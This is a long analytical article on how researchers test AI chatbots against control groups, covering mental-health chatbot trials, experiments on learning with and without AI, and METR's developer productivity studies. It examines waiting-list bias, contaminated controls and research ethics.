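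Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suspects that people feel less lonely when they can give support as well as receive it. The message logs fit this idea. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students expressed far less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. The trial did not test this explanation, though, because none of the groups had a chatbot that needed looking after.

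The result also depended on when the students were assessed. They were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal, so a trial that stopped there would have reported a benefit. But two weeks of these small improvements did not reduce their loneliness. Most of the students had not been very lonely at the start, which left little room for improvement, and Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, says chatbots might still help more isolated people, such as some elderly adults.

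### Therabot and a waiting list that improved

Researchers at Dartmouth College built Therabot, a chatbot based on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* describes their trial of 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 people to use Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. For four weeks, Therabot users received daily prompts to chat, and they kept their access without prompts for another four.

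Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) leads with a 51% average reduction in symptoms among people with depression. That figure compares Therabot users with themselves before the trial. The waiting list improved as well, as these average changes on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, show:

| | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
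| After four weeks | −6.13 | −2.63 | −3.50 |
| After eight weeks | −7.93 | −4.22 | −3.71 |

The waiting-list group improved 43% as much as the Therabot group after four weeks and 53% as much after eight. So only about half of the 51% reduction goes beyond the improvement on the waiting list. Some people had probably volunteered when they felt especially bad and then recovered on their own. About 27% of participants were also receiving other treatment.

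The remaining difference is large by the standards of psychological research. For anxiety and for concerns about weight, Therabot users improved by about 0.8 SD more than people on the waiting list after four weeks. Only seven people dropped out, so differences in who dropped out can't explain much of the gap.

Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, followed 1,284 new users of a mental-health chatbot called Ash. Over four weeks, users' sleep, relationships and satisfaction with life improved by between 0.20 and 0.26 SD. The study had no control group, so it can't separate the chatbot's effect from improvement that would have happened anyway. In the Therabot trial, people on the waiting list improved by 0.44 SD on depression, calculated in the same way, without using the chatbot. The comparison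 is rough, because the outcomes differ and people with clinical symptoms have further to recover, but it shows that the passage of time alone could produce gains as large as those of the Ash users. The Ash study also included only people who answered the questionnaire in week four.

### Flourish and the students who waited

Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested the Flourish app on students who had not come forward for treatment. In the autumn of 2024 they randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at two American universities and a community college to use the app or join a waiting list. Flourish combines a chatbot called Sunnie, which ran on OpenAI's models, with exercises such as complimenting someone. The researchers asked the app group to use it at least two days a week for six weeks. The last survey was completed by 74% of the app group and 70% of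 the waiting list.

By week six, students with the app reported more positive feelings than those on the waiting list, by 0.33 SD. Part of that gap may have existed from the start, because the estimated trends show it widening by only 0.22 points every two weeks, or 0.66 points (about 0.2 SD) in total. Loneliness fell in both groups, slightly faster with the app. Students with the app also gained more in resilience and sense of belonging at college. The app had no significant effect on depression, anxiety, stress or negative feelings.

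Two of the reported benefits, in mindfulness and flourishing (a broad measure of meaning, relationships and self-acceptance), arose because scores fell among students on the waiting list while app users' scores stayed level. The decline in flourishing was marginal. Cachia and colleagues conclude that the app protected students from a decline, which is reasonable if the term's deadlines wore everyone down. If the decline instead came from some waiting-list students' disappointment at missing out, the app did not protect its users.

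The statistical evidence is also fragile. The paper's summary of changes over time covers 11 measures, eight of them with p-values between 0.013 and 0.040. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the app had no effect. A strict correction for 11 tests would require a p-value below 0.005, and none of them meets it, though that correction is overly strict when the measures overlap, as these do. Cachia and Zhao are employees and directors of the company that makes Flourish, and another author holds shares in it.

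Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that, without an active control, they cannot rule out that students improved because they felt supported, or reported improvement because they thought the researchers wanted it. They point out that 58% of the users who were asked about the app spontaneously described feeling better, but people who felt better only because they expected to would have written the same thing.

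### How a waiting list inflates the benefit

Participants' expectations are one reason to distrust a comparison with a waiting list. Participants in the Therabot and Flourish trials knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms or mood. Only those with the chatbot had reason to expect an improvement, which could have affected their ratings.

The groups in a trial can also differ in how much attention they get. According to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Therabot users spent about six hours on average with the chatbot. Staff reviewed its messages after it sent them and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. The researchers tried to keep their own contact with the two groups equal, but people on the waiting list had no equivalent of the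 six hours with the chatbot. In a letter that MindSite News published as *Therabot Study Flawed and Biased*, the chair of a psychotherapy association objected to comparing Therabot users with people who did nothing, because talking about one's problems tends to be better than doing nothing.

Expectation and attention can raise the chatbot group's scores. A waiting list can also slow the control group's improvement, because people who expect help in a month may put off looking for a therapist, taking up exercise or talking to a friend. Furukawa and colleagues looked for such an effect in *Waiting list may be a nocebo condition in psychotherapy trials* (2014), which pooled 49 trials of CBT for depression with 2,730 participants. (A nocebo is something harmless that makes people worse because of what they expect from it.) The odds of a substantial improvement were 2.9 times as high for people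 who received no treatment as for people on a waiting list, with an interval from 1.3 to 5.7.

Suppose that half of the people who get a treatment improve substantially, compared with 20% of people on a waiting list. The treatment appears to help an extra 30 people in every 100. If the odds of improving were 2.9 times as high with no treatment as on a waiting list, 42% of an untreated group would improve, and the benefit would shrink to 8 in every 100. The real distortion may be much smaller, because the 2.9 estimate is imprecise and people in trials with no treatment may have differed from people in trials with waiting lists. No one has measured it for chatbots.

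Two trials published in 2026 tested a therapy chatbot against a stronger competitor. The first, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026), compared a therapy app called ChatMind with ChatGPT and with a control group that only filled in questionnaires. The three-week trial had 147 participants, none of whom were receiving psychiatric treatment at the time. ChatMind users' depression scores fell by 0.47 SD more than the control group's, but by only 0.03 SD more than those of the ChatGPT users. Someone who already has ChatGPT and is deciding whether to pay for ChatMind needs the second figure, although a company advertising the app would quote the first.

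The ChatGPT group also did better than the control group, by 0.44 SD. Both chatbots may have relieved depression, or both groups may have benefited from having something to do and expecting it to work. The control group was in practice a waiting list, because the only reward for taking part was access to ChatMind, and the control group's members had to wait three weeks for it. More than a third of all participants did not complete the final survey, and those who liked AI were more likely to stay.

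In the second trial, reported in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) recruited 540 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression. They offered one group Limbic Care, a chatbot app they had developed, and the other a digital workbook with the same CBT exercises. Over six weeks, the app group opened their materials 2.4 times as often and spent 3.8 times as long on them. Anxiety and depression fell by similar amounts in both groups, so a comparison with a waiting list would probably have made the app look effective.

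Anxiety fell more among users who chose the app's guided therapy sessions, but this may be because they already differed from the other users. McFadyen and colleagues treat the finding as an idea for further research.

In *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*, Druart, Faria and colleagues (2026) warn that a dull control may inflate a chatbot's apparent benefit, while an active control that is itself a treatment may hide it. They suggest that an adequate control may need to match the chatbot's notifications, appearance and interactivity, as well as the time people spend on it.

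*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* reports a trial of two versions of the Woebot therapy chatbot, one with generative AI and one that followed fixed rules. Neither the 160 participants nor the researchers were supposed to know who had which. In another trial, which the peer reviewers summarise in *Review Reports*, some participants received therapy from a human but believed it came from an AI. Both designs keep participants' expectations roughly equal between groups. But the more closely the control resembles the chatbot, the less the trial shows about what life without a chatbot would be like.

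### Could the control groups use ChatGPT?

In most of these trials, nothing seems to have stopped people in the control group from using other chatbots. Guingrich and Graziano describe a "non-AI control group", but their paper mentions no rule against using other chatbots during the three weeks and no check on whether anyone did. Cachia and colleagues describe the waiting list as the status quo, with existing college support and no access to Flourish, and do not mention other chatbots. UBC mentions no rule for the students who kept a journal, and The Mental Elf mentions none for the people waiting for Therabot.

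Kuta and colleagues told the control group not to use any chatbot for psychological help, but they describe no check that people complied. The instruction also allowed other uses, so someone could ask ChatGPT to plan a difficult conversation with their boss and still be following it.

Some control participants must have had similar help elsewhere. Van Swearingen and colleagues cite surveys in which 17% of college students had used ChatGPT for mental health support and 22% of young adults had used AI tools for mental health advice. Suppose that an app improves wellbeing by 0.3 SD compared with no chatbot, and that a share s of both groups already gets equally good help from ChatGPT, so that the app adds nothing for them. The trial will then find an effect of

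0.3 × (1 − s)

The result is 0.25 SD when s is 17% and 0.15 SD when s is 50%. Researchers who repeat the Flourish trial every few years could therefore measure a shrinking benefit even if the app works as well as before.

The trials are still useful. A university considering Flourish wants to know what the app adds for students who already have ChatGPT on their phones, and a comparison with students who carry on as normal can show that. But those students are not a control group without exposure to chatbots. Researchers could at least measure their exposure by asking about other chatbots in each survey. The Replika participants already completed four surveys and sent in screenshots, so one more question would have added almost no work.

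### When is it acceptable to withhold a chatbot, or to assign one?

Randomly assigning people to a treatment is hard to defend if the researchers already know which group will be better off. Equipoise is the uncertainty that makes random assignment acceptable. In *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (1987), the philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued that disagreement among informed experts is enough, even if the individual researcher has already formed an opinion. By this standard, a psychologist who is sure that companion chatbots are bad for people may still run a trial of them if well-informed colleagues disagree.

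People who suspect that chatbots make users dependent will object to assigning one to a lonely person, and people who suspect that chatbots relieve depression will object to withholding one from a depressed person. If both suspicions are credible and concern the same people, experts are divided, which is a reason to run the trial. The decision is harder when a chatbot helps with one thing and may harm another. In the UBC trial, Sam improved students' mood after a conversation but did not change their loneliness. An ethics committee has to weigh such effects against each other, often before anyone has measured them all.

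Equipoise also depends on the control group. After the Therabot trial, it is harder to argue that we don't know whether eight weeks with a supervised therapy chatbot is better for people with depression than eight weeks with nothing. We still don't know whether Therabot works better than a workbook or the same number of hours with a human therapist. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health calls for an active control in future research, as does a review of chatbots for eating disorders, *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care*. Their reasons are scientific, but there is also an ethical case for using one.

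The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for medical research, generally requires researchers to test a new treatment against the best proven one, with exceptions such as when no proven treatment exists. Depression has proven treatments, so researchers who use a waiting list need to justify it, usually by arguing that people would have waited anyway. Kuta and colleagues put the average wait for mental health services at more than three months, and The Mental Elf quotes the head of a British mental health trust as saying that waits for psychological therapy now exceed a year, so four or eight weeks on a trial's waiting list seems to deprive people of nothing. This argument weakens if the promise of a chatbot leads people to stop looking for other help, because the delay harms them as well as biasing the result.

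Researchers most often address the charge of unfairness by giving the control group the chatbot later. Everyone in the trial by Kuta and colleagues eventually got ChatMind. But once the control group has the chatbot, there is no longer a group without it for comparison, so researchers can't measure effects over a year or more. Dependence and lost friendships, two of the harms people worry about most, might take that long to develop.

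Researchers can also let the control group keep its usual care. Nobody loses care they already had, and the results apply directly to clinics. But usual care differs from person to person. In the Therabot trial, 17 of the people already in treatment were receiving both medication and psychotherapy. A growing number of people also ask ChatGPT for help as part of their usual care.

People in crisis are mostly missing from these trials. According to the registry entry in Veeva's *Chatbot for depression anxiety and eating disorders*, the Therabot trial excluded anyone in treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis. McFadyen and colleagues excluded people who said they were at risk of harming themselves or others. The exclusions are defensible because a chatbot might respond badly to someone in crisis, and people on a waiting list would get no response. But people in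 crisis use chatbots anyway. Druart and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that 1.2 million users a week tell ChatGPT about thoughts of suicide. The trials therefore offer the least guidance on the people to whom a mistake could do the most harm, and the average benefits they report may not extend to suicidal users.

None of the trials in this section set out to recruit children, and research with minors faces stricter limits. American federal rules generally require a parent's permission and, if the child is old enough, the child's agreement. They also restrict research that involves more than minimal risk and offers the child no direct benefit. An ethics committee would have good reason to refuse a study that gave a companion chatbot to 12-year-olds who had never used one. It could more easily approve a study that asked 15-year-olds who already use one to stop for two weeks. But that study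 would measure the effect of stopping, so the effect of starting will probably remain unknown longest for minors, the age group parents worry about most.

Trials in schools can also be unfair to pupils. If one class revises with a chatbot, another revises without it and both sit the same graded exam, random assignment may affect some pupils' marks. Researchers can reduce the unfairness by using ungraded tests, or by having the classes swap after one unit so that each has the chatbot for half of the material. Swapping gives a reliable comparison only if the effects of the first unit do not carry over into the second, as a lasting loss of skill would. In the Flourish trial, students in every group earned course credit for completing surveys, so their assignment did not directly affect their grades.

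A short deactivation experiment with informed consent avoids most of these objections. Adult users know what they are giving up and can leave the study at any time, and for most of them the risk is small. But someone who talks to a chatbot every night to get through a depression may be giving up their main source of support, so researchers should screen for such people and offer them other support. Consent also limits who takes part. Some programmers have refused to work without AI even for a study, and people who depend on a chatbot for comfort have more reason to refuse. The trial will then mostly measure how abstaining affects people who can easily manage without a chatbot.

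## Experiments in classrooms and laboratories that forbid AI for one task

Most people will give up chatbots for an hour if a researcher asks them to. Experiments on learning and thinking can therefore include a randomly assigned group that does the same task without any AI, which most trials of companionship lacked.

### Ten minutes with a chatbot, then none

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with 1,222 Americans. In the first two, people solved fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Half or slightly more of them had a GPT-5 chatbot beside the problem. It had been given each problem and its solution, so people could get the answer just by typing "answer?". After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the chatbot and gave everyone three final problems to do alone. The third experiment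 used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance test. People could skip any problem, and the researchers took skipping as a sign of giving up.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: had AI earlier | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: had AI earlier | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
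| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Experiment 1 has the most striking results, but they are also the least trustworthy. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. People with the chatbot could meet the second requirement by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only six of the 191 with it, so the weak solvers removed were mainly from the group without AI. If all 49 had stayed and solved none of the final problems, the gap between the groups would have disappeared, with both solving 55%. That is the extreme case, but people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems would probably not have solved many of the three final ones.

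Liu and colleagues recognised the problem and gave everyone in Experiment 2 a short pretest before the chatbot appeared. They excluded people based on the pretest, and lost about 12% of one group and 13% of the other. The gap in solving fell from 17 points to 6, or 0.20 SD, and the gap in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. In Experiment 3, which had a much smaller sample, the gaps were larger, at 0.42 SD on both measures.

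Cramer (2026), in *Cognitive scientists found using AI for just 10 minutes impairs brain performance*, reported that people who lost the chatbot solved about 20% fewer problems and skipped twice as many. Those figures roughly match Experiment 1, but in Experiment 2, which was larger and fairer, people who lost the chatbot solved 8% fewer.

The 6-point drop may reflect missed practice rather than damage to anyone's ability. People without AI had just worked through 11 problems by hand, while many of those with AI had copied answers. In both fraction experiments, one of the three final problems had also appeared among the practice problems. A third group that spent the ten minutes on something unrelated could have tested this explanation. If its members had also solved about 71%, the chatbot would only have deprived people of some practice.

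Motivation is also hard to judge from these experiments. Liu and colleagues paid a flat fee and told participants that correct answers would not affect it, so anyone who skipped finished sooner for the same money. Skipping may show that people lose patience when an easy task suddenly becomes laborious, rather than that they lose the capacity to persist. Participants worked online, and the researchers asked them not to use other AI tools or Google but do not report checking whether they complied.

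### People who asked for answers and people who asked for hints

At the end of Experiment 2, people in the chatbot group said how they had used it. Their scores on the final problems differed a good deal:

| Use of the chatbot | People | Solved | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| No chatbot available | 277 | 77% | 7% |

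Access to a chatbot was assigned at random, but participants chose what to ask it. Someone who wants to finish quickly will ask for answers, and will probably also put less effort into the last three problems. Comparing participants who asked for answers with those who asked for hints therefore doesn't establish that asking for answers does harm and asking for hints does not. Liu and colleagues say that these comparisons are not necessarily causal.

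The people who ignored the chatbot show how strong this selection is. They scored 12 points higher than people who had no chatbot, although neither group used one. Having a chatbot they didn't use is very unlikely to have made them better at fractions, so most of the gap must come from which people turn down help.

Liu and colleagues point out that the groups had similar pretest scores. But the pretest had three easy problems, and it did not predict how well the 37 abstainers would do. Their solve rate rose by 11 points between the pretest and the final problems, compared with one point for people without a chatbot. If the pretest missed what made the abstainers different, the same may be true of the answer-seekers.

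To find out whether hints are safer, researchers would have to assign some people a chatbot that gives only hints. Bastani and colleagues did something close to this in Turkish high schools, in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). Some pupils practised mathematics with ordinary GPT-4, some with a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions, and some without AI. During practice, pupils with ordinary GPT-4 did 48% better than those without AI, but they did 17% worse in a later exam that everyone took without AI. The version with hints reduced this harm. This is better evidence for hints than the table above, because the pupils did not choose their version.

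The 17% sounds much worse than the 8% in Experiment 2, but in standard deviations the two losses are almost identical, 0.19 and 0.20.

### A trial in which AI helped

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports the opposite result for 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it. Half could use any AI tool and had a ChatGPT account open on the screen. The other half could use Google, Wikipedia and the library, but no AI chatbots. Everyone then took a test without any help, and another, with new questions, about a week later.

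Students without AI answered 56.3% of the first test correctly, and those who could use it scored 6.7 percentage points higher. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead, or 0.27 SD. The p-value of 0.027 implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly half a point to nearly ten points, so the gain may be small, but a loss like the one in Turkey looks unlikely in this setting. About two thirds of the students who could use ChatGPT used it. Dividing the gain on the first test by that share gives a gain of about 10 points for the students who used it because they could.

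The control group was about as reliable as such groups get. Contractor and Reyes advertised "a study on learning" without mentioning AI, so neither AI enthusiasts nor people who refuse to use it had a special reason to sign up. Two supervisors watched each room. Attendance was the same in both groups, and 97% of the students came back for the second session. Even so, AI-detection software flagged 12.8% of the control group's text. Some of those flags must be false positives, but a few students may have broken the rule against using AI.

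Cheating on the first test is a more serious complication. Students with access to AI were 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the test's rules, perhaps because they still had ChatGPT open. Contractor and Reyes estimate that the cheating explains at most about a third of the immediate gain.

The essay results are less certain than the test results. In a March 2026 draft, Contractor and Reyes wrote that graders had rated the AI group's first essays higher. In the July version, that difference is small and imprecisely estimated, and the improvement appears instead in the essays that students wrote unaided a week later. The test gains barely changed between the two versions.

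### Why the signs differ

The Middlebury students and the people solving fractions did different tasks for different rewards, and then took different tests. Any of these differences could have reversed the result.

In the fraction experiments and the Turkish classrooms, people learned by working through the problems, and a chatbot that supplied the answers removed that work. At Middlebury, students had to understand something new, and they could use AI for some of the writing while still doing the reading themselves. Those with AI spent 12% less time on writing and 10% more on reading and searching. The Middlebury students also had more to learn than the Americans solving fractions, who were mostly using a skill they already had. Before they started, the Middlebury students had answered only 30% of the questions correctly.

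This explanation fits the pattern in 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments, which Contractor and Reyes compared with their own result. The average effect was a gain of 0.18 SD, and losses tended to occur where AI could do the practice for the learner. But new material does not guarantee a gain. In another experiment they cite, software engineers who learned an unfamiliar programming library with an AI assistant did substantially worse on a later test without the assistant.

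Rewards may matter as much as the task. Middlebury students earned lottery tickets for correct answers and knew they would have to show what they had learned. The prizes totaled $3,000, or about $14 per student. Liu and colleagues' participants earned nothing for learning, so copying made sense for anyone who wanted to finish. Of those with a chatbot, 61% said they had used it mainly for answers. Contractor and Reyes classed 32% of the Middlebury students who used AI as having had it do the work for them.

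The time limit probably helped as well. Middlebury students had to stay for at least 50 minutes, so they had little reason to finish early and could spend the time AI saved them on reading. Outside a laboratory, they might have spent it on something else. Contractor and Reyes therefore warn that their result concerns learning per unit of time, and that widespread use of AI could still reduce how much students learn.

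Liu and colleagues tested people on the same kind of problem moments after taking the chatbot away, so some of the loss may reflect annoyance or the effort of switching back to working by hand. The annoyance would have passed a week later, but by then people might also have forgotten some of what they had learned.

No single experiment varied all these factors, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Researchers could find out cheaply by repeating the fraction experiment with four groups, with or without a chatbot and with or without pay for correct final answers, and testing everyone again a week later. If pay removed most of the gap, the problem would be motivation. My guess is that the task is the larger factor, because the Turkish pupils did worse in a school subject they had ordinary reasons to learn.

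### Eighteen people and a fourth essay

The best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), had only 54 participants. It recorded their brain activity as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. Each group of 18 wrote three essays in separate sessions. Eighteen participants returned for a fourth essay, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without tools and those who had written without tools used ChatGPT.

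Kosmyna and colleagues used electroencephalography (EEG), which measures small voltage changes through electrodes on the scalp, to estimate how strongly activity in different brain regions was linked. The links were weakest in people writing with ChatGPT, who also had more trouble quoting from their own essays. When these people switched to writing alone, the links grew stronger but stayed weaker than in people who had written alone from the start. The paper's subtitle includes the phrase "accumulation of cognitive debt".

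With 18 people in each group, the 95% interval for a simple difference between two groups extends about 0.7 SD either way. If the 18 who returned for the fourth session split evenly, the interval there extends 1 SD either way. Significant results from small samples also tend to overstate the true effect. With nine people in each group, a difference must reach about 1 SD to be significant, so if the true difference were 0.2 SD, any significant result in the right direction would be at least about five times the true difference.

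Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculated that the study needed about 159 participants for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Many researchers accept an 80% chance, but the study's 54 participants would still be too few by most standards for the number of comparisons involved. The EEG analysis included up to 1,000 tests. At the usual threshold, about 50 of 1,000 tests would be significant by chance alone, and Stanković and colleagues could not tell how consistently the researchers had corrected for this.

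They also found contradictions. According to the results section, people who had switched from ChatGPT to writing alone quoted their fourth essay more accurately than those who had switched the other way, but according to the discussion section, they quoted it less accurately. People who used a search engine could quote their essays as well as people who used no tools, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that relying more on tools means remembering less.

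In the fourth session, everyone returned to a topic they had already written about, but nobody wrote in the same way as in the first three. The session therefore had no comparison group of people who had always written alone, and adding participants to the same design would not fix this. Brain activity might be lower simply because the topic is familiar, a possibility the neuroscientist Adam Green also raised in Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* (2025).

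Kosmyna had already conceded part of this, telling Scientific American that stronger links are not necessarily good or bad, since they can reflect deeper engagement or an overloaded mind, and that the study cannot show what habitual use does. In their *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"* (2025), Kosmyna and Hauptmann ask journalists not to write that chatbots make people "dumber" or to use words such as "harm" and "brain damage". The project page for *Your Brain on ChatGPT* calls the conclusions preliminary and lists the small, local sample among the limitations. These statements came out before the critique by Stanković and colleagues, so they do not answer its points about statistics and inconsistent reporting. They are also in tension with the paper's abstract, which says ChatGPT users underperformed "at neural, linguistic, and behavioral levels" over four months.

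### Four weeks and no detectable change

In *Efficiency Without Cognitive Change*, Benítez, Ceballos and colleagues (2025) measured changes in general abilities instead of performance on one task. Over a seven-week study, they randomly assigned 30 adults to do eight sessions of puzzles, trivia, reading and similar tasks, with or without ChatGPT. The sessions took four weeks. Before and after them, everyone took four parts of a standard intelligence test without help: arithmetic, vocabulary, finding what two words have in common, and spotting what is missing from a picture.

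People with ChatGPT did much better on several of the tasks, including the crossword and the trivia. On the intelligence test, the two groups' scores changed by similar amounts. Both groups improved at arithmetic and the pictures, probably because they had seen the questions before, and got slightly worse at vocabulary. Without the control group, someone could have attributed these changes to ChatGPT.

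Benítez and colleagues conclude that AI "optimizes how we perform, not how we think", but a study of 30 people is too small to support that. Even if each person's two scores had a correlation of 0.8, the interval for the difference in change would extend nearly half an SD either way, so the results would not rule out a loss more than twice as large as the one in the Turkish exam. The published statistics also imply 31 participants, not 30, a small discrepancy but a discouraging one in so small a study. Benítez and colleagues describe the study as a pilot.

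### From a bad ten minutes to a lasting decline

Liu and colleagues warn that if their effects accumulate, the result could be "profound and difficult to reverse". Whether they do accumulate depends on how much of the loss is left when a person next uses a chatbot. Suppose each daily session lowers unaided performance by d, and a fraction r of any existing loss remains the next day. With daily use, the total loss approaches

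d + dr + dr² + … = d / (1 − r)

If d is 0.2 SD, the figure from Experiment 2, and none of the loss remains overnight, the loss never exceeds 0.2 SD. If half remains, it levels off at 0.4 SD. If 90% remains, it levels off at 2 SD, enough to take an average pupil close to the bottom of the class. If all of it remained, a hundred sessions would add up to a loss of 20 SD, which is absurd, so the loss must fade or reach a limit.

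Liu and colleagues did not measure r, because they tested everyone only once, immediately afterwards. They say they do not know whether the loss lasts for hours or days. The formula also assumes that each session causes the same loss, but people might learn to use chatbots better or practise the skill at other times.

The other experiments help only a little. Contractor and Reyes tested students after a week, but they had found a gain, so they had no loss to track. Benítez and colleagues repeated the sessions for four weeks and found no loss, but they had too few participants to detect a moderate one. The MIT study lasted four months, but students had 20 minutes for each essay, so the ChatGPT group spent only about an hour writing with it under the researchers' instructions before the final session. The researchers did not control the students' use of chatbots during the rest of those months.

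### One session without AI in a life with it

More than 80% of Middlebury students were already using AI when Contractor and Reyes ran their experiment, so most of the control group were AI users who went without it for 35 minutes. Because both groups were already in the habit of using AI, comparing them cannot show the effects of habitual use.

Let Y(h, s) be a person's score on an unaided test. Here h is 1 for someone with a history of using AI and 0 for someone without one, and s is 1 if the person studied with AI in this session and 0 if not. In a group made up of AI users, the experiment estimates the average of

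Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)

A parent or teacher who worries about years of chatbot use wants to know about

Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)

The effect of using AI for one task and the effect of using it regularly can have opposite signs. Suppose that people who have never used AI score 80 after studying alone. Regular users score 70 after studying alone, because they have lost the habit of taking notes, and 75 after studying with AI. An experiment on regular users would correctly find that AI raises scores by 5 points, but would miss the 10-point drop that regular use had already caused. A larger sample would make the estimate of the 5-point gain more precise, but would still not detect the drop.

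Researchers can compare participants with different histories of AI use. Contractor and Reyes did this and found no systematic difference in how much AI helped. But if adoption in their sample matched the rest of the college, at most about 40 of the 211 students were non-users, or about 20 in each group. Those students had also chosen not to use AI for reasons of their own.

Being used to AI may also change how people behave when a researcher takes it away. Middlebury students in the group without AI guessed that AI would have raised their score on the second test by 25 points, about five times the real effect. Someone who believes that might try less hard without AI, which would inflate its apparent benefit much as a waiting list can.

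The participants in the seven-week study had very little experience of AI, which makes them unusually close to new users. However, Benítez and colleagues do not mention any rule against using ChatGPT between sessions, or any record of whether anyone did. Supervisors can watch participants in a room for 35 minutes but not throughout seven weeks. A school that bans AI from lessons for a year has the same problem when pupils do their homework. The ban would produce a group that uses AI less, so researchers who want to study pupils who have never used it have to find them, as one study in a Chinese county did.

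## METR's study of 2025 and 2026: programmers who would not work without AI

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do and what risks they pose, has run two experiments on how fast programmers work with and without AI. They are useful here because METR recorded in detail how a no-AI condition failed, though neither experiment measured cognition or wellbeing. By late 2025 many programmers did not want to work without AI, even for $50 an hour, and METR decided it could no longer rely on the results.

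### A coin toss for every task

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to write. Each programmer listed real tasks in advance, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether each task was AI-allowed or AI-forbidden. Programmers could use any AI tools, or none, on allowed tasks. On forbidden tasks they could not use generative AI, except through search engines that sometimes rely on it.

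Each programmer worked under both conditions, so a few unusually fast people could not easily distort the comparison. Because the programmers listed their tasks before the coin toss, they could not save the easy ones for one condition. Most recorded their screens, and the researchers found only three instances of cheating in 54 recordings.

The recordings may have affected the work. Domenic, who did 19 of the tasks over several weekends, wrote that being watched prevented distraction. If being watched helped more during unaided work than during waits for an AI tool, the tasks where AI was forbidden went faster than they normally would have.

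Becker and colleagues measured the effect as

(average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

Across 246 tasks, allowing AI increased completion time by 19%, after adjusting for how hard the programmers had expected each task to be. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. The result is now dated because it comes from the tools of February to June 2025, and it covers only programmers who had worked on the same code for five years on average.

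METR began a second round in August 2025 with 57 programmers, 10 of them from the first round, and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe this round in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

| Round | Programmers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
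| Late 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objected to posts that presented the −18% as proof of an 18% productivity boost. METR thinks AI probably sped programmers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February describes the method as "now unreliable".

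### How the no-AI condition leaked

Some programmers never joined the study. According to METR (2026), a growing share said they would not want to do half of their work without AI, even though METR would pay them and let them choose the tasks. One programmer from the first round was "torn" between wanting to help and liking AI too much to give it up. The study therefore lost the programmers who expected the most from AI.

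Others joined the study, but 30% to 50% of programmers told METR they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Both kinds of refusal happen before the coin toss, so the tasks where AI is allowed are still comparable to those where it is forbidden, and the study gives a fair estimate for the people and tasks it includes. But that estimate no longer describes programmers' work in general.

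Programmers also left some tasks unfinished when AI was forbidden, and one completed none of those tasks. This is a different kind of problem because it arises after the coin toss. Suppose half of all tasks take 2 hours by hand and half take 10, and AI cuts every task's time by 20%. The averages should be 6 hours without AI and 4.8 with it. If programmers abandon half of the long tasks when AI is forbidden, the tasks they finish without it average only about 4.7 hours, and AI appears to slow people down slightly. Adjusting for how long each programmer expected a task to take would correct much of this, but not for tasks that turned out to be harder than expected. METR judged this problem less severe than the first two.

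The programmers' tools also made it hard to measure how long each task took. Many now used agents, AI programs that carry out a task largely on their own, and worked on something else while they waited. A single hour might cover two or three tasks.

### Was it the AI or the pay?

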